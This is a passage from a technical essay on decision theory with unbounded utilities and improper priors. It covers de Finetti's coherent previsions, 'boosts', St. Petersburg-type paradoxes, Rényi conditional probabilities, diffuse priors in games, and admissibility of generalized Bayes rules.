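When utility is bounded, the probabilities of all events fix the value of every gamble, because we can round the payoffs as finely as we like. For unbounded gambles, the expected utilities in the previous section came from a particular definition of the integral. We can see how much that definition adds from Bruno de Finetti's approach, which starts from the values of gambles and treats probabilities as a special case.

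### Prices first

De Finetti asks a person to name a price P(X) for each gamble X, and he calls this price the *prevision* of X. She must be willing to buy or sell any quantity of X at this price. If she buys α units, she gains α(X − P(X)), and a negative α means that she sells. Her probability for an event is her price for a gamble that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

One practical reason to begin with prices is that people often estimate an average without first working out a probability distribution (Crisma, Gigante and Millossovich, 1997, *A Notion of Coherent Prevision for Arbitrary Random Quantities*). For example, an insurer can estimate the average claim from last year's total payout and the number of claims.

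Her prices are *coherent* if no finite set of trades at those prices makes her lose at least some fixed positive amount in every state. Formally, for all gambles X₁, …, Xₙ that she has priced and all real numbers α₁, …, αₙ,

sup Σ αᵢ (Xᵢ(s) − P(Xᵢ)) ≥ 0,

where the supremum, the least upper limit of her total gain, runs over all states s. The bettor who paid $75 for a ticket on a claim and $30 for a ticket on its denial violates this condition, since the total gain is −$5 in both states.

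De Finetti gave a second definition that doesn't involve trading. The person announces her previsions as forecasts and is penalized by the square of each error. Her forecasts are coherent if no rival set of forecasts would lower the total penalty by at least some fixed positive amount in every state. Forecasts of 0.75 for a claim and 0.30 for its denial fail this test too, because forecasts of 0.725 and 0.275 would lower the total penalty by 0.00125 whether or not the claim is true. De Finetti proved that the two definitions allow the same previsions, and Schervish and colleagues extend this result to unbounded gambles and to many other penalties.

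De Finetti showed that prices for bounded gambles are coherent if and only if they are the expected values under some finitely additive probability. For these gambles, it makes no difference whether we start with prices or with probabilities.

### Infinite prices

Some unbounded gambles can't have a finite price. Suppose a person with a diffuse prior over the integers will sell the gamble |n| for 1,000 units. The same gamble with its payoffs capped at 2,000 pays 2,000 on all but finitely many integers, so she will buy it for 2,000. After both trades she has paid 1,000 more than she received, and the capped gamble never pays more than the one she sold, so she loses at least 1,000 whatever the integer is. With a high enough cap, the same happens at any other finite price. Crisma and colleagues use an example of this kind to argue that ∞ and −∞ must be among the possible previsions.

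Schervish and colleagues interpret a price of ∞ as a commitment only to buy the gamble, at any finite price, and a price of −∞ as a commitment only to sell it, at any finite price. The coherence condition changes only for gambles with infinite prices, where we replace P(X) with an arbitrary finite number and allow only the values of α that match the side of the trade the person accepts.

Crisma and colleagues define coherence without mentioning trades. They require the combined price of any finite combination of gambles to lie between the lowest and highest possible combined payoffs, but impose no condition when the combined price has the form ∞ − ∞. Schervish and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree for all unconditional prices.

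### Why 10 is a coherent price for a gamble worth 2

Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the gamble X pays k units if this takes k tosses. The probability of k is 1/2ᵏ, so the expected value of X is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …, which is 2. Schervish and colleagues show that a person who prices all bets on events according to these countably additive probabilities can still coherently choose any price for X from 2 upward, including ∞.

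A price below 2 exposes her to a sure loss. If her price is 1.9, an opponent can buy X from her for 1.9 and sell her ten bets, one for each k from 1 to 10, which pay k units if the game takes exactly k tosses. At her own probabilities, the ten bets cost her 1/2 + 2/4 + … + 10/1024, or about 1.988. If the game ends within ten tosses, the winning bet pays her exactly what she owes on X. If it lasts longer, she owes more than 10 and receives nothing from the bets. In every case she loses at least 0.088 units.

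Now suppose her price is 10. The opponent sells her X for 10 and looks for bets that will take back whatever X pays. But a finite collection of bets on events can cost her only up to some fixed amount B, whichever events he chooses. If the game lasts more than B + 10 tosses, X pays her more than she loses on everything else, so a sure loss is impossible. He also can't force one by buying X from her for 10. That trade gains her 8 units on average under her probabilities, and bets at fair prices don't change the average, so she must come out ahead in some state. (He could succeed with infinitely many bets, one for each k, but coherence as de Finetti defined it covers only finite collections.)

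The *fundamental theorem of prevision* generalizes this reasoning. Suppose a person already has coherent prices for some gambles. Let Y be any total gain she could get from finitely many trades she accepts. For a new gamble X, let a be the least upper bound of the numbers f for which some Y satisfies Y + f ≤ X in every state. Let b be the greatest lower bound of the numbers f for which some Y satisfies X ≤ f − Y in every state. Then a ≤ b, and the coherent prices for X are exactly those in the interval from a to b.

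For the coin gamble, a is 2 because finite collections of bets can approximate X from below as closely as we like. No finite collection stays above X in every state, so b is ∞. If X paid 2ᵏ instead of k, the prices of the approximations from below would have no upper limit, so a would also be ∞ and she would have no choice about X's value.

De Finetti proved an early version of the theorem for events. Schervish and colleagues extend it to unbounded gambles and infinite prices. They also show that a person can price every remaining gamble, one at a time, without becoming incoherent, though each price they choose may narrow the choices for later ones.

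### The boost

In *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane define a gamble's *boost* as its price minus its expected value. The coin gamble X has an expected value of 2, so a person who prices it at 10 gives it a boost of 8. The boost of a sum of gambles is the sum of their boosts, and a bounded gamble always has a boost of 0.

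Capping X at any level therefore removes the whole boost. One gamble pays the amount by which X exceeds 1,000, and nothing if the game ends within 1,000 tosses. Its payoff is X minus X capped at 1,000, so she must price it at slightly more than 8, although the probability that it pays anything is 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. She must also price the excess over a million at more than 8.

If she prices X at 10, she can't give X² any finite price, even though its expected value is only 6. X² is always at least 1,000 times the excess of X over 1,000, so its price must be at least 8,000. It is also at least a million times the excess of X over a million, so its price must be at least 8 million, and so on without limit. The price of the square root of X, however, must equal its expected value. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that if X has a finite positive boost, every power of X above the first has an infinite boost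 and every positive power below the first has none.

### An integral that does not come from a measure

The usual definition of expected value builds an integral from the probabilities of events. A *Daniell integral* starts instead with a linear rule for valuing functions. The measure of a set is then the value this rule gives to the function that is 1 on the set and 0 elsewhere.

Schervish and colleagues use a finitely additive version. Its domain is a collection of gambles that contains every constant and every sum and multiple of its members. A rule L that gives each of them a value, possibly infinite, is a *finitely additive expectation* if it meets three conditions:

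- If X never pays more than Y, then L(X) ≤ L(Y).
- L(αX + βY) = αL(X) + βL(Y), unless the right-hand side has the form ∞ − ∞.
- L(1) = 1.

These are essentially the conditions for a mean, without the restriction to bounded gambles. Schervish and colleagues prove that on a collection of this kind, the finitely additive expectations are exactly the coherent price systems.

Daniell's integral also has to satisfy a continuity condition, which makes the measure countably additive. The finitely additive version has no such condition, so the measure no longer determines the integral of every unbounded gamble. Two expectations can assign the same probability to every event, while one gives the coin gamble a value of 2 and the other a value of 10. This can happen even when the probabilities are countably additive, as they are for the coin.

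### Prices for a random integer

Let v(n) be the number of times 2 divides the integer n. Under every uniform prior, v(n) has an expected value of 1, but any price from 1 to ∞ is coherent for a gamble that pays v(n).

Crisma and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every gamble with a lower limit but no upper limit. If the probability of a payoff above k doesn't approach 0 as k grows, the only coherent price is ∞. If it does approach 0, the coherent prices are the expected value and everything above it. For gambles with only an upper limit, the expected value is the highest coherent price instead of the lowest. If the payoffs have no limit in either direction, every price from −∞ to ∞ is coherent. In the table, we assume that the person has priced only bets on events, using a uniform prior:

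| payoff on the integer n | expected utility | coherent prices |
|---|---|---|
| the fractional part of n√2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v(n) | 1 | 1 to ∞ |
| n if n is a power of 2, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 to ∞ |
| 2 to the power v(n) | ∞ | ∞ |
| \|n\| | ∞ | ∞ |
| n | depends on the prior, may be undefined | −∞ to ∞ |

The last row holds even under a uniform prior that gives the positive integers probability 1. Under that prior, the gamble n has probability 1 of paying more than any given amount. Yet a person with that prior can coherently price it at −∞, because its losses on the negative integers are unlimited and finitely many bets on events can't cancel them. Schervish and colleagues give a similar example with countably additive probabilities. The coin game determines a positive integer, and a gamble loses k units on each negative integer −k. These losses have total probability 0, but −∞ is still a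 coherent price for the gamble.

Many people will think that payoffs on a set of probability 0 shouldn't affect a price. Berti, Regazzini and Rigo, in *Strong previsions of random elements*, complain that ordinary coherence lets someone price a gamble at 7 while giving probability 0 to its paying more than 5. One such gamble on the integers pays n if n is a power of 2 above 5, and 5 otherwise. Their stricter condition, *strong coherence*, ignores payoffs on a set of probability 0, so the price of this gamble must be 5, and the price of the gamble in the third row must be 0.

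But strong coherence doesn't rule out boosts in general. The probability that v(n) exceeds 1,000 is tiny but positive, and so is the probability that it exceeds any other number. No null set contains all the large payoffs, so every price from 1 to ∞ is strongly coherent. Berti and colleagues note that a strongly coherent set of prices may fail to be the integral for any finitely additive probability.

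### Same distribution, different value

A person could avoid all the oddities so far by always pricing a gamble at its expected value. Seidenfeld and colleagues find a problem with gambles of infinite expected value that she can't avoid this way.

A fair coin lands heads for the first time on toss n, and someone then tosses a second fair coin. The gamble Z is the usual St. Petersburg gamble, which ignores the second coin. The gambles H and T pay more than Z on one side of the second coin and usually less on the other:

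| gamble | second coin lands heads | second coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |
| H | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2 |
| T | 2 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ |

All three gambles pay 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. But whenever Z pays 2ⁿ, H and T together pay 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2, which is 2 units more than two copies of Z.

H, T and Z all have infinite prices, so Seidenfeld and colleagues compare two gambles by the price of their difference. If a person is indifferent between H and Z, her price for H − Z is 0. If she is also indifferent between T and Z, her price for T − Z is 0, and by linearity so is her price for H + T − 2Z. But H + T − 2Z always equals 2, so its only coherent price is 2. She must therefore prefer H to Z or T to Z, although all three gambles have the same probability of paying any given amount. If she treats the two sides of the second coin alike, she will value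 H and T at 1 unit more than Z each.

A uniformly distributed integer n can replace both coins. We write n as 2^v(n) times an odd number m, as in 12 = 2^2 × 3, and let v(n) + 1 be the number of tosses. The second coin lands heads if m leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4, and tails if it leaves a remainder of 3. (We can treat 0 as 1.) For n = 12, Z pays 8, H pays 2 and T pays 16. Remainders on division by powers of 2 determine all the probabilities, so the three gambles have the same distribution under every uniform prior.

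When expected values are finite, indifference among all gambles with the same distribution is possible only if their prices include no boost. Let X pay n if the first coin takes n tosses. A second gamble pays n + 1 if the second coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, and a third pays 1 on heads and n + 1 on tails. These three also have the same distribution, and the second and third together always pay 2 more than X. If all three have the same price c, then 2c = c + 2, so c must be 2, the expected value. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's *Some results about unbounded expected utilities* gives 10, 4 and 8 as an example of prices for three such gambles that involve no sure loss. The first price includes a boost of 8, the sum of the boosts of 2 and 6 in the other two.

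The St. Petersburg version is more serious because no choice of prices avoids it. Seidenfeld and colleagues extend it from the fair coin to any case where the probabilities of successive states shrink by at most some constant factor at each step.

This result conflicts with theories that rank gambles by their probability distributions alone. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, H, T and Z are the same lottery, so the theory rules out preferring one to another. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009) note in *Preference for equivalent random variables* that preferences in Savage's theory also depend only on the utilities and their probabilities. Savage's theory avoids the conflict because his full set of axioms implies that utility is bounded.

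Someone who keeps both unbounded utility and the ranking of distributions can't assume that trades she would accept separately are acceptable together. Suppose she owns H and T, and doesn't mind exchanging either of them for a copy of Z. After both exchanges she has lost exactly 2 units, however the coins land. She can avoid this loss by evaluating her holdings as a whole. She prefers H + T to 2Z, which has a different distribution, so she would refuse to make both exchanges together. This is consistent, but she can no longer judge a trade without knowing what else she owns.

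De Finetti's approach has the advantage that each trade has its own price, and the price of a package is the sum of the prices of its parts whenever that sum is defined. It also avoids Christiano's contradiction, in which replacing every prize in a lottery with a better one gives back the same lottery. If preferences can depend on more than the distribution of prizes, the original gamble and its replacement are different gambles, and one may be better.

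### Is the prior the prices or the probabilities?

Suppose two people assign the same probability to every set of integers, but one values the gamble v(n) at 1 and the other values it at 3. They have different priors if a prior is a finitely additive expectation, which assigns a value to every gamble. If a prior is a probability measure, they have the same prior and at least one of them is using it incorrectly.

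Treating the prior as a set of prices lets every gamble have a value. Under a uniform prior that gives the positive integers probability 1/2, the gamble n has no defined expected utility, but the fundamental theorem guarantees that it has a coherent price. However, the person's beliefs about which events are likely don't constrain this price, because any other price would also be coherent.

Price systems are also harder to combine than probabilities. Any mixture of two uniform priors is another uniform prior. But if one person prices the gamble n at ∞ and another prices it at −∞, the average of their prices is undefined. Crisma and colleagues note that a mixture of two coherent price systems therefore need not exist when the gambles are unbounded.

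If the prior is the measure, we need a further rule to select one integral. The standard rule in probability theory is continuity from below, which requires the values of gambles to obey the monotone convergence theorem. This rule gives the coin gamble a value of 2. De Finetti refused to require continuity from below because it rules out every probability that is finitely but not countably additive, including every uniform prior over the integers.

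A weaker rule requires only that the price of a nonnegative gamble be the limit of its prices as we raise a cap on the payoffs. Every finitely additive probability can satisfy this rule, and it gives the expected utilities of the previous section, including 1 for v(n). It excludes boosts because a boost is the amount by which a gamble's price exceeds this limit.

Crisma and colleagues reach the same values from a different requirement. They prove that if a person has a probability for every event and wants a finite price for every gamble with a finite expected value, she must price each of these gambles at its expected value. For example, she can't raise the price of X from 2 to 10, because that would force an infinite price on X², whose expected value is 6.

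They want finite prices because the quantities people deal with in practice are usually bounded, and unbounded gambles are convenient mathematical models of them. This is a good reason for an actuary, but a weaker one for someone who thinks there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, because for that person the unbounded gamble isn't a model of a bounded one. But the boost is hard to defend even on that view. A person who prices v(n) at 3 must pay more than 2 units for the excess over 1,000, and more than 2 for the excess over any larger number, although the probability of receiving anything approaches 0 as that number grows. She can't justify these prices by the probabilities or sizes of the payoffs, because both are the same for someone who prices v(n) at 1. So when the expected value is finite, the measure together with the capping rule is the more plausible account of what her prior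 commits her to.

Seidenfeld and colleagues consider other rules that might bring de Finetti's theory closer to ordinary expected utility. One is von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Archimedean principle*, which requires that if Y is better than X and worse than Z, some mixture of X and Z with a small enough chance of Z is worse than Y. This excludes infinite prices, since any chance of the St. Petersburg gamble, with 1 unit otherwise, would be better than 2 units for certain. But it allows finite boosts, which continuity from below excludes. Anyone who adopts the Archimedean principle and allows the coin game has to accept bounded utility.

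They also describe a compromise that allows only finite prices and requires continuity for unbounded gambles whenever the probabilities of events are continuous. They are not satisfied with it because they think it would restrict merely finitely additive probabilities to compact sets, such as closed intervals of finite length, and so could not reproduce textbook inference with improper priors.

The capping rule doesn't help to compare H with Z because it gives both the value ∞. Their difference has no expected value either, since its expected gains are infinite when the second coin lands heads and its expected losses are infinite when it lands tails. Someone whose prior is only a measure can say that H + T is worth 2 units more than two copies of Z, but has no basis for ranking H against Z. Someone whose prior is a full set of prices must prefer H or T to Z, but the probabilities don't determine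 which one, or by how much.

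## Can an improper prior guide decisions without being a probability?

By itself, the improper prior that puts weight 1 on every integer can be used only to compare finite sets, but Bayes' rule often turns it into an ordinary probability given some evidence. The prior itself is neither a finitely additive probability nor a set of prices for gambles.

### Bayes' rule with an infinite total

Suppose an instrument measures an unknown integer with an error of −1, 0 or 1, each with probability 1/3. It shows 7, so the integer must be 6, 7 or 8. If w(n) is the prior weight of each integer n, the total that Bayes' rule divides by after a reading x is

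f(x) = Σ P(x given n) · w(n).

With weight 1 on every integer, the terms are 1/3 for 6, 7 and 8 and 0 for all other integers. These terms sum to f(7) = 1, so 6, 7 and 8 each have a posterior probability of 1/3.

If each integer n has utility n, the prior gives no expected utility, but the posterior gives 7. Every utility function has a finite expectation after this reading because only the integers 6, 7 and 8 are still possible. For example, a utility of 2ⁿ has an expected value of (64 + 128 + 256)/3, or about 149.

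This is true only because the error has a limit. Suppose instead that an error of k has probability 1/3 × 1/2^|k|, so large errors are unlikely but possible. The posterior after a reading of 7 is still proper, and the expected value of n is still 7. But the expected value of 2^|n| is now infinite, because each step up from 7 halves the probability and doubles the payoff. Evidence can turn an improper prior into a proper posterior, but a person with unbounded utility then has the same difficulties as someone with unbounded utility who started with a proper prior.

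*On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (Lindqvist and Taraldsen, 2017) points out that the formula gives a proper posterior exactly when f(x) is greater than 0 and finite. It fails if the person learns only that the integer is even, since this leaves weight 1 on each of infinitely many even integers. Every yes-or-no question has this problem for at least one answer, because the weights of the two answers add up to infinity and so can't both be finite.

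Numerical data can also leave the posterior improper. *Statistics with improper posteriors* (Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist, 2018) considers events that occur at an unknown average rate λ, with a prior weight of 1/λ. The posterior is proper if one event occurs in the first hour, but if none occurs, the posterior weight is e^(−λ)/λ, which has an infinite total because of the weight near 0. The paper also considers Haldane's prior, 1/(p(1 − p)), for an unknown chance of success p. Three successes in ten trials give a proper posterior with a mean of 0.3, but ten successes or ten failures in a row give an improper one.

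An improper posterior is easy to overlook when there are several unknowns. Suppose the instrument measures the sum of two unknown integers a and b, and every pair has weight 1. A reading of 7 leaves infinitely many pairs with a sum of 6, 7 or 8, so the posterior is improper. But for any fixed value of a, b has only three possible values, each with probability 1/3. Gibbs sampling, a common computer method, draws each unknown in turn, given the current value of the other. Each draw comes from a proper distribution, so the program runs without an error message. Lindqvist and Taraldsen show this for a similar model with normally distributed errors, where the simulated values of the two unknowns drift without settling down but their sum looks stable.

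Given any value of a, the sum of a and b is 6, 7 or 8 with probability 1/3 each. When f(x) is infinite, Lindqvist and Taraldsen reject the inference from this that the sum has the same probabilities overall. We can see why by sorting the remaining pairs into groups of four, each with one pair that adds up to 6, one that adds up to 7 and two that add up to 8. Given any of these groups, the sum is 8 with probability 1/2. The weights give no reason to prefer one way of sorting over the other.

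### Probabilities that always need a condition

Alfréd Rényi proposed in 1955 to treat conditional probabilities as basic. In his theory, a *conditional probability space* assigns a probability P(A given B) to every event A, but only for conditions B from a certain collection. The collection must not contain the impossible event, must contain the union of any two of its members, and must include a sequence of conditions that together cover all possibilities. The probabilities must also fit together. If B is part of a larger condition C, then

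P(A given B) = P(A and B given C) / P(B given C).

For equal weights on the integers, the sets we can condition on are the nonempty finite ones, and P(A given B) is the fraction of B that belongs to A. An even number has probability 1/2 given the integers from 1 to 4, but it has no probability without a condition. We also get 1/2 if we start with the integers from 1 to 10 and then condition on those from 1 to 4, because {2, 4} has probability 0.2, {1, 2, 3, 4} has probability 0.4, and 0.2/0.4 = 1/2.

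Rényi proved that every such system comes from a countably additive measure that may have infinite total mass. Taraldsen and colleagues therefore define a prior as a whole class of measures that differ only by a constant factor, so giving every integer weight 1 is the same prior as giving every integer weight 5. Under this definition, the prior is also a consistent description of someone's opinions about comparisons within finite sets.

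In the 2017 paper, Lindqvist and Taraldsen treated the posterior as undefined whenever f(x) is infinite. Taraldsen and colleagues extend Rényi's approach to improper posteriors. In the example with the unknown rate, the prior weight 1/λ makes a rate between 1 and 2 as probable as one between 2 and 4, given that it lies between 1 and 4. After an hour without events, the conditional probability of the lower range rises from 0.5 to about 0.79. If an event then occurs in the second hour, updating again gives a proper posterior, the same one we get from using both hours at once. So the observer did learn something from the first hour, even though it didn't produce a probability distribution. *Improper posteriors are not improper* (2017) holds that such a posterior can reflect complete or partial ignorance that remains after the data.

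Someone who has to act after that first hour can compare two ranges of rates, but she still can't calculate an expected utility, because she would have to divide by an infinite total. Rényi's theory gives her an expected utility only under a further condition that makes the total finite.

### Limits of proper priors

People usually justify an improper prior by saying that it approximates a proper one. A uniform prior on the integers from −n to n is proper. For a reading of 7, it gives the same posterior as the improper prior when n is at least 8. Lindqvist and Taraldsen report a general theorem by Bioche and Druilhet (2016). A sequence of proper priors converges to an improper prior if their weights, each multiplied by a suitable constant, converge to the improper prior's weights. The theorem states that the posteriors then converge in the same sense if the probability of the data varies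 continuously with the unknown quantity.

But how large n has to be depends on the reading. Under a uniform prior from −1,000 to 1,000, a reading of 1,001 makes it certain that the integer is 1,000, whereas the improper prior still allows 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002. A reading of 5,000 has probability 0 under the proper prior, so Bayes' rule gives no posterior. Hirotugu Akaike argued in 1980 that we should therefore think of an improper prior as a limit of proper priors that depend on the data. That describes the calculation well, but a prior chosen after seeing the data is not a weighting the person held beforehand.

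The approximation can also fail when we compare a definite hypothesis with a diffuse one. Suppose we give probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the integer is 0, and 1/2 to the hypothesis that it was drawn uniformly from N integers centred on 0. A reading of 0 has probability 1/3 under the first hypothesis and 1/N under the second, so the posterior probability of the first is N/(N + 3), which approaches 1 as N grows. If we instead give the first hypothesis a weight of 1/2 and put weight c on every integer under the second, the posterior probability of the first is (1/6)/(1/6 + c). This depends on the constant c, which didn't matter before, and equals 1/4 when c = 1/2 and 1/2 when c = 1/6.

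A version with normal distributions is known as the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. With an improper prior for the diffuse hypothesis, the posterior probability of the definite one is at most 0.285 whatever the data, but it approaches 1 if we instead use wider and wider proper priors. Lindqvist and Taraldsen, following Bioche and Druilhet, explain that the mixtures of the two hypotheses don't converge to a mixture of their limits. As the diffuse half spreads out, its weight in any fixed region disappears relative to the weight on the definite hypothesis. Someone therefore can't use an improper prior to decide whether to act on a definite hypothesis or a diffuse alternative unless they can justify the constant.

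### Expected numbers of points

A preprint by Harremoës (2025), *Improper Priors via Expectation Measures*, gives the weights a meaning without limits or truncation. The weight of a set is the expected number of random points in it, rather than the probability that a single point lies there. An expected number can be greater than 1 or infinite.

A uniform prior over the integers can be interpreted as a process in which points appear at random moments on each integer, at an average rate of one per hour. If each point produces a reading with an error of −1, 0 or 1, all equally likely, then points with a reading of 7 appear on 6, 7 and 8, at an average rate of one every three hours on each. The first such point is equally likely to be on any of the three, which agrees with the posterior from Bayes' rule. Harremoës proves this agreement for any condition whose weight is positive and finite. Without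 such a condition there is no first point, because infinitely many points appear in any stretch of time, however short.

Harremoës has two objections to the textbook method of cutting the prior off at some large number. First, someone has to choose the cutoff before seeing the data, and some observations will then lead to a very different posterior. Second, the cutoff often removes the reason for choosing the prior. For example, we might choose equal weights because they don't change when we shift the integers, but weights that stop at 1,000 do change.

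In *On Bayes' theorem for improper mixtures*, McCullagh and Han (2011) interpret improper priors as random collections of points. They wanted to satisfy a demand Dennis Lindley defended in 1973, that every prior should be a proper probability. Their prior is a proper probability distribution over sets of points, though not over single points. To apply Bayes' rule, the observer has to fix in advance a range of readings that will contain only finitely many points.

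This shows that the calculation describes a possible random process. But that process produces infinitely many integers, while the person with the instrument believes there is one unknown integer. McCullagh and Han warn that a rule derived from the process need not do well by a standard that assumes a single unknown and a single observation. Their interpretation doesn't guarantee that its posteriors are coherent, or that no other rule always does at least as well.

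### A value before the evidence

Some decisions must be made before seeing the evidence. In *On Defining Ex Ante Payoffs in Games with Diffuse Prior*, Ambrus and Kolb mention a management consultant who must decide whether to take a job before examining the firm. Economists who use a diffuse prior (by which Ambrus and Kolb mean a limit of proper priors) often avoid such questions by calculating only the payoffs that follow a given signal.

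Ambrus and Kolb consider all *diffusing* sequences of proper priors on the real line, which are roughly those where the probability within any fixed region of finite length becomes increasingly uniform. Two examples are uniform distributions from −n to n and normal distributions with variance n. On the integers, the corresponding requirement is that the ratio between the probabilities of any two integers approaches 1. A payoff has a defined value only if its expected value approaches the same finite limit along every such sequence.

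A constant payoff passes this test. So does a payoff that equals 1 between 0 and 1 and equals 0 elsewhere, and its value is 0. The test fails for a payoff that equals 1 on all numbers from 0 up and equals 0 on the negative numbers. If the priors are uniform from −n² to n, the expected payoff approaches 0 as n grows, but if they are uniform from −n to n², it approaches 1. For n = 1,000, the expected payoffs are about 0.001 and 0.999.

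The test leaves far more gambles without a value than shift-invariance does. Every shift-invariant prior over the integers gives the even numbers probability 1/2. In the sets of Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié, even numbers increasingly outnumber odd ones. If we extend those sets to the negative integers and put a uniform prior on each, the priors form a diffusing sequence, but the probability of an even number approaches 1. Under the test, a bounded payoff on the integers has a defined value only if it approaches the same number in both directions.

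No unbounded payoff on the integers has a finite value by this test. Suppose the payoffs have no upper bound and the expected payoff approaches a limit L along some diffusing sequence. For each prior in the sequence, we can pick an integer with payoff u, choosing larger and larger payoffs as we go, and move a fraction 1/u of the prior's total probability to that integer. This adds about 1 to the expected payoff. The probability we move shrinks to 0 and the chosen integers leave every finite set, so the new sequence is also diffusing, but its expected payoff approaches L + 1. The same argument works with losses if the payoffs have no lower bound.

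The main theorem of Ambrus and Kolb assumes that a player's expected payoff given the state stays within fixed bounds. It applies to games in which some players receive a signal equal to the state plus noise, and in which shifting the state and these players' actions by the same amount changes no payoff. A strategy is *stationary* if shifting the signal shifts the action by the same amount, as with "report the signal plus 2". When all players use stationary strategies, their expected payoffs are the same in every state, so every diffusing sequence gives the same limit. A strategy is *nearly stationary* if it approaches a single stationary strategy as the state goes to infinity in either direction.

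The theorem has two parts. If all players use nearly stationary strategies, their payoffs have defined values. Conversely, suppose a class of strategies contains all the stationary ones and every combination of its members has a defined value. Then it contains only nearly stationary strategies, each with the same payoff as some stationary one. (Ambrus and Kolb call such a class *admissible*, a word that statisticians use for something else.)

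To prove the second part, Ambrus and Kolb assume that each action stays within a limited range around the signal. Any strategy must then almost match some fixed pattern over a set of states of infinite length. A strategy that is not nearly stationary almost matches two different patterns in this way. One diffusing sequence can put nearly all its probability on states where the player follows the first pattern, and another can do so for the second. Against suitable opponents, the two patterns have different payoffs, so the expected payoff has no single limit.

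For example, someone reads x from the instrument, reports an estimate of the integer, and loses the square of the error. For every integer, the average loss is 2/3 for reporting x and 5/3 for reporting x + 1. Reporting x when it is negative and x + 1 otherwise has an average loss of about 2/3 or 5/3 depending on the sequence, so this rule has no defined value. Ambrus and Kolb also need to assume that no two strategies always have the same payoffs. Otherwise, someone could report x − 1 for negative readings and x + 1 for others, which has a defined loss of 5/3 without being nearly stationary.

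A rule can have a good value and still do badly in many states. For example, the rule that reports 0 for every reading x from −100 to 100, and x for all other readings, is nearly stationary, and its value is a loss of 2/3. But if the integer is 50, the loss is 2,500. Under this prior, mistakes that happen only on a finite set of integers don't affect a rule's value.

Ambrus and Kolb discuss using a single sequence, such as uniform distributions from −n to n, when the problem has a natural starting point like the status quo. The rule that changes at 0 then has a value of 7/6, halfway between 2/3 and 5/3. But some rules still have no value. If a player makes an error of 1 only on stretches from 1 to 2, 4 to 8, 16 to 32 and so on, and on their negative counterparts, the average squared error keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3 as n grows. Choosing a sequence also adds a judgment about where the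 integer is likely to be, which equal weights were supposed to avoid.

### How good are the resulting rules?

A *generalized Bayes rule* picks, for each reading, the action with the lowest expected loss under the formal posterior from an improper prior. With squared-error loss, that action is to report the posterior mean, which is x in the instrument example.

Statisticians call a rule *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some state. If a proper prior gives every integer positive probability, any rule that minimizes expected loss is admissible, provided that loss is finite. A rival that did better on one integer and no worse on the others would have a lower expected loss. This argument fails for equal weights, because an average loss of 2/3 on each integer adds up to infinity, as do the losses of most rivals.

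Reporting x is still admissible in this example. Consider a rival that reports x + h(x). We can assume that h(x) always lies between −1 and 1, since the integer is never more than 1 away from x. If the integer is n, the rival's average loss is

2/3 + (2/3)[h(n + 1) − h(n − 1)] + (1/3)[h(n − 1)² + h(n)² + h(n + 1)²].

If the rival never does worse, this is at most 2/3 for every n. When we add these inequalities from n = −k to k, most of the first-bracket terms cancel, leaving only four values of h near the ends. The squares therefore have a finite sum, so h approaches 0 in both directions. The four end terms then also approach 0, so the squares must sum to 0, which means h is 0 everywhere and the rival always reports x.

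With more unknowns, a generalized Bayes rule can be inadmissible. Suppose we measure p unknown real numbers, each with an independent normal error of variance 1, and our loss is the sum of the squared errors in our estimates. Equal prior weight everywhere gives a posterior centred on the measurements, so the generalized Bayes rule is to report them unchanged. Its average loss is p in every state. This rule is admissible for one or two unknowns, but Charles Stein proved in 1956 that it is inadmissible for three or more.

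Willard James and Stein later gave an explicit rule that does better than using the measurements unadjusted. It multiplies each of the p measurements by 1 − (p − 2)/S, where S is the sum of their squares. With ten measurements and S equal to 40, for example, each shrinks by 20%. The rule's average loss is p minus (p − 2)² times the expected value of 1/S, which is less than p in every state. With ten unknowns that are all 0, the average loss falls from 10 to 2. The gain is much smaller when the unknowns are far from 0, and is about 0.006 when their squares add up to 10,000.

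The gain is always positive, but it approaches 0 as the unknowns move away from the origin. The expected gain is therefore 0 under a finitely additive prior that gives every bounded region probability 0, just as the gamble that pays 1/(1 + |n|) has an expected value of 0 under a diffuse prior over the integers. Someone with such a prior is indifferent between the two rules, even though one is better in every state.

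A weaker standard, *extended admissibility*, allows for this. A rule meets it if no rival beats the rule by at least some fixed positive amount in every state. Any rule that minimizes expected loss under a finitely additive prior meets this standard if that loss is finite, because a rival with a fixed advantage everywhere would have a lower expected loss. David Heath and William Sudderth studied the connection in the 1970s. *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2019) extends one of Heath and Sudderth's theorems to cases where the result depends on whether we average over the data or the unknowns first. If a rule's average loss is bounded and the rule isn't optimal under any finitely additive prior, then some rival beats it by a fixed amount in every state.

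Reporting the measurements unchanged is extended admissible, so it is optimal under some finitely additive prior despite Stein's result. But Schervish and colleagues prove that if any rule is optimal under a given prior, some admissible rule is too. The two rules have the same expected loss, so the prior alone gives no reason to prefer the admissible one, but the person can still choose it because no other rule dominates it.

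In the instrument example, every uniform prior over the integers also leads to reporting x. Under such a prior, h(n + 1) and h(n − 1) have the same expected value, because they differ only by a shift. The rival's expected loss is then 2/3 plus the expected value of h², so it is at least 2/3. With a proper prior, a person can always get an expected loss slightly below 2/3. For a uniform prior on 100 integers, the lowest possible expected loss is about 0.657, because readings near either end narrow down the integer.

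Reporting x is also a *minimax* rule, meaning that its worst average loss is as low as possible. Any rule with a worst average loss below 2/3 would have an expected loss below 2/3 under every uniform prior, which is impossible. The uniform priors, unlike any proper prior, are *least favourable*, meaning that they make the lowest achievable expected loss as high as possible.

Schervish and colleagues prove that the same thing happens much more generally. They assume only that losses have a lower limit, and allow both priors and random choices between rules to be finitely additive. A minimax rule and a least favourable prior then always exist, and every minimax rule is optimal under that prior. Every admissible rule is optimal under some prior, and every inadmissible rule has an admissible rule that dominates it. Heath and Sudderth's 1972 minimax theorem covered bounded average losses, but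 the new one allows losses with no upper limit, including infinite ones.

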